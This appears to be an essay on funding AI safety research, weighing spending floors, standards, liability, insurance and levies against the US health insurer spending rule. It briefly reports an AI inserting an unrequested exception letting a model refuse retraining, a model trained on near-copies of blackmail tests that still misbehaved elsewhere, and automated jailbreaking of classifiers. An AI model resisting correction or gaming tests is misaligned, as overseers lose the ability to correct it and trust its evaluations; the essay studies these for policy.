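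AI can already do a lot of guardrail testing. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, or ways to get past its classifiers, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays hundreds of outsiders to look for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, want more safety testing to work this way, so that adding compute increases confidence in the results without requiring more researcher hours.

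It is easy to tell whether a jailbreak worked, but much harder to tell whether an alignment experiment was sound. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents about AI models accepting correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The training then failed to make the model accept objectionable retraining. Lundqvist calls this "highly anecdotal", but a researcher supervising hundreds of such experiments could easily miss a similar mistake.

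It is also hard to predict which research will be useful. Lindsey's team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A law that specified the kind of research to fund could easily have kept both teams on their old plans.

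Extra money would probably buy useful research, but with diminishing returns if it arrived faster than the field could grow. Raising the required minimum over several years would give developers time to train people and learn which work they can leave to AI.

### The 80 percent rule for health insurers

Since 2011, US law has required health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical claims and improvements in care. The minimum is 80 percent for plans sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individual customers and spends $79 on claims and improvements in care has to give them a $1 rebate. Insurers owed over $1 billion in rebates for 2011.

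*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) uses insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013 to study the rule's effects. It compares insurers that had been below the minimum with insurers that already met it, before and after 2011. Other parts of the same health reform took effect around then, so the comparison can't rule out every other cause. But the change was abrupt, and enrolment figures suggest that an influx of sicker customers doesn't explain it.

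Among insurers selling to individuals, those below the minimum raised the share they spent on claims by about 7 percentage points, almost the full amount they were short. They did this mainly by paying more in claims, with no lasting change in premiums. Their claims were on average 7 percent higher than expected from earlier trends and the other insurers' experience, and 11 percent higher by 2013. For employers' plans, claims rose by an estimated 2 percent, but that estimate is imprecise.

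The rule had removed a reason to control costs. If an insurer with $79 in claims bargains with a hospital to keep claims from reaching $80, the insurer pays for the bargaining but its customers get the dollar saved. The insurers that had been below the minimum also seem to have cut administrative spending, which pays for such bargaining. Relabelling administrative costs as care explains little of the change.

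Patients may still have benefited. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase in claims probably lowered what patients paid out of pocket. Cicala and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase went to better coverage and how much to higher prices, so they don't say whether the rule did more good than harm.

A spending floor for AI could have a similar effect on costs. If a developer had to use 10 units of compute for safety and its researchers found a way to get the same results with 7, it couldn't move the other 3 to something more profitable. The developer would therefore have little reason to look for methods that use less compute.

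But the insurance rule was meant to lower premiums, so higher spending counted against it, while a floor for AI is meant to raise spending. Insurers did raise theirs by about as much as the law required. Enforcement seems to have been important. Before 2011, 29 states had some minimum, but they generally judged insurers on forecasts rather than actual spending. In states with a minimum of 75 percent or more for individual plans, insurers that missed it in 2010 provided over 40 percent of that coverage.

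An insurer that can pass higher claims on to customers can also gain from higher costs, because the 20 percent it keeps is then a share of a larger sum. An AI developer earns nothing extra by wasting safety compute, so it has no reason to spend more than the required minimum.

In one respect, the comparison with insurers probably makes a spending floor for AI look better than it should. Insurers pay doctors and hospitals for treating real patients, so the extra money probably bought some care, and outside records show where it went. AI developers would use safety compute internally, and could run large experiments that produce no useful findings. They could also relabel other work as safety much more easily than insurers could relabel other spending as care.

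### What other rules would reward

The table compares a floor with three alternatives, and with a levy that would make developers pay for research by other people.

| Rule | What the regulator or court must know | What the firm is rewarded for | How it fails if nobody can measure safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Which work counts, and how much the firm spent | Spending the required amount | The work counts but achieves little |
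| Binding standard | Which test results show that a model is safe enough | Passing the tests | A model passes and then misbehaves elsewhere |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, and sometimes whether the firm was careful | Avoiding harm it expects to pay for | The firm underestimates the risk until something goes wrong |
| Compulsory insurance | Which risks need cover, and how much | Whatever lowers its premium or keeps its cover | The premium depends on the firm's size more than on its care |
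| Levy | The size of the firm's budget | Nothing, if the rate is the same for everyone | The fund backs the wrong research |

Where good tests exist, as they do for classifiers and much of external security, a binding standard is better than a spending floor, although tests can't reveal every bribed employee. A standard preserves a developer's incentive to be efficient, which a spending floor removes.

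An alignment standard could reward the wrong kind of training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the temptation tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A regulator that tested only for blackmail would have approved both models. Secret tests would help if they differed from the published ones in kind and not just in detail. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even Anthropic's auditing can't rule out catastrophic behaviour by Opus 4.5.

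The case for a spending floor is stronger when no good standard exists yet, because the required spending can fund the research needed to write one. If someone develops a reliable test for hidden goals, the law could start requiring models to pass it. Until then, a regulator can at least check that a developer is working on the problem.

Under liability, regulators have the least to decide in advance, and a developer may know more about its own risks than they do. The effect depends largely on whether the rule is negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Trout notes that courts tend to judge this by comparing the company with others in its industry, so if every developer neglects alignment research, neglecting it may look reasonable. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, which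 gives it a reason to take more care than its rivals.

Neither kind of liability works well for damage greater than a company can pay. In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill could bankrupt most of the start-ups developing frontier AI, perhaps including Anthropic. By October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, enough to pay that bill but not one for $1 trillion. Liability also depends on tracing the harm to a developer, which is difficult if the damage is widespread or takes years to appear.

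### When insurance would work

Trout expects compulsory insurance to make AI safer only if the law makes insurers examine the worst risks closely. In Trout's view, requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents would do little. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own.

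Trout's preferred law would cover only the few frontier developers. Each would need about $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and chemical, biological and nuclear harm. The law would ban developers from buying this insurance from a captive, an insurer the developer itself owns. Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they don't, the government would make ordinary insurers share the risk.

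Nuclear power is the model for insuring frontier AI. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and sets premiums partly on what the inspectors find. It is the only provider of some of the insurance that the law requires, so no rival can benefit from its safety work while charging less for that insurance. A single insurer for frontier AI could similarly refuse to cover a developer until the developer had isolated its test systems or limited access to its model weights.

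That depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout discusses the doubts of Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on insurance against hacking. Those insurers struggle to compare companies' technology, so they rely on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. For AI, a premium set that way would encourage developers to sell less or release models more slowly, but wouldn't reward them for better alignment. Trout thinks such a premium would still help, because competition pushes developers to release too much too soon.

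Insurers have also done better with dangers they already knew about. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI insurer would presumably handle attacks on power grids better than a kind of misalignment nobody had thought of. No company can insure against human extinction, but Trout hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would lower that risk too.

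The scrutiny matters more than the money, since $2 billion in coverage would pay for only 0.2 percent of $1 trillion in damage. Even so, Trout expects private insurers to be reluctant to offer much more than $500 million without government pressure.

### Smaller companies and China

A spending floor set as a percentage of the research budget is a fairly light burden on smaller developers, because the required amount falls with the budget. At ten percent, a developer with a $300 million research budget would have to spend $30 million. A binding standard could take a larger share of a small developer's budget than a large one's, because a thorough set of tests may cost both nearly the same amount.

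Compulsory insurance could be worse for the small developer. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the cover each year for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or up to two-thirds of the developer's research budget. Trout suggests requiring less cover from less active developers if the law includes them.

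The small developer's $30 million may still be too little for a serious research programme of its own. The law should let the developer pay into a shared programme instead, where the money could buy more safety.

Critics may also object that a floor would help China catch up. How much it would help depends on the size of the floor and which chips it diverts. In Gan's model, moving 5 percentage points of compute from capability research to safety would delay progress by about two and a half weeks, while halving capability research's share would delay it by about four months. If the American lead is about a year, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a modest floor would shorten it only slightly, but a very high one could shorten it by a third or more.

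These numbers are rough, and a lead can also shrink for other reasons. If a foreign government steals the weights of the best American model, much of the lead disappears at once. The part of a spending floor that pays for external security would therefore help protect the lead. Taking the chips from customers would avoid the delay, but some of those customers might switch to foreign rivals.

### Easy projects and company control

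A company with a spending quota might choose easy projects, such as training a model on near-copies of a test. This uses a lot of data, reliably improves a score and produces an impressive chart. If the law counted only training compute, training on the largest set of near-copies would earn about 28 times as much credit as training on the more useful advice conversations.

Requiring companies to publish their results would make such projects easier to criticise. A regulator could also have outside scientists review the largest projects each year and refuse credit for those that produced no new knowledge. Reviewers would sometimes misjudge unusual ideas, so they should reject only clear cases of waste.

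A harder objection to answer is that companies would still control research about their own products. They decide which questions to study, who gets chips and which results to publish. A team whose findings could delay a profitable release depends on the company for its budget, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

A levy on developers could pay for research that they don't control. A levy of 1 percent of compute spending would raise about $500 million a year from OpenAI, based on its planned spending for 2026, and about $220 million from Anthropic, based on its spending rate in the second quarter. The total of about $720 million is almost nine times what the three main philanthropic funds gave in 2022. It would pay for 360 researchers at $2 million each, which is probably too many to find quickly. A 0.25 percent levy would raise about $180 million, enough for 90 researchers.

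The levy could also work alongside a spending floor, much as rebates do in health insurance. A developer that had to spend 10 percent on safety but spent only 7 percent would pay the other 3 percent into the research fund. Developers would have less reason to invent projects to fill their quotas, and smaller ones could comply easily by paying into the fund.

Independent researchers need information and access to models as well as money. Samyani and Jozdien had to create their own training data because OpenAI hadn't published the details of its data, and they tested the method on open models. The law would have to give grant recipients secure access to frontier models and enough compute to experiment on them. It should also keep developers from choosing who gets the grants, although their staff could advise on which experiments are practical.

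A flat-rate levy gives developers no reason to be careful, because they pay the same whatever they do. Trout makes this criticism of the US oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, and thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. For disasters too large for private insurers, he suggests that the government could charge developers premiums based on risk and spend the money on safety work. This would reward careful developers and fund research, but the government would first need a way to tell which developers are careful.
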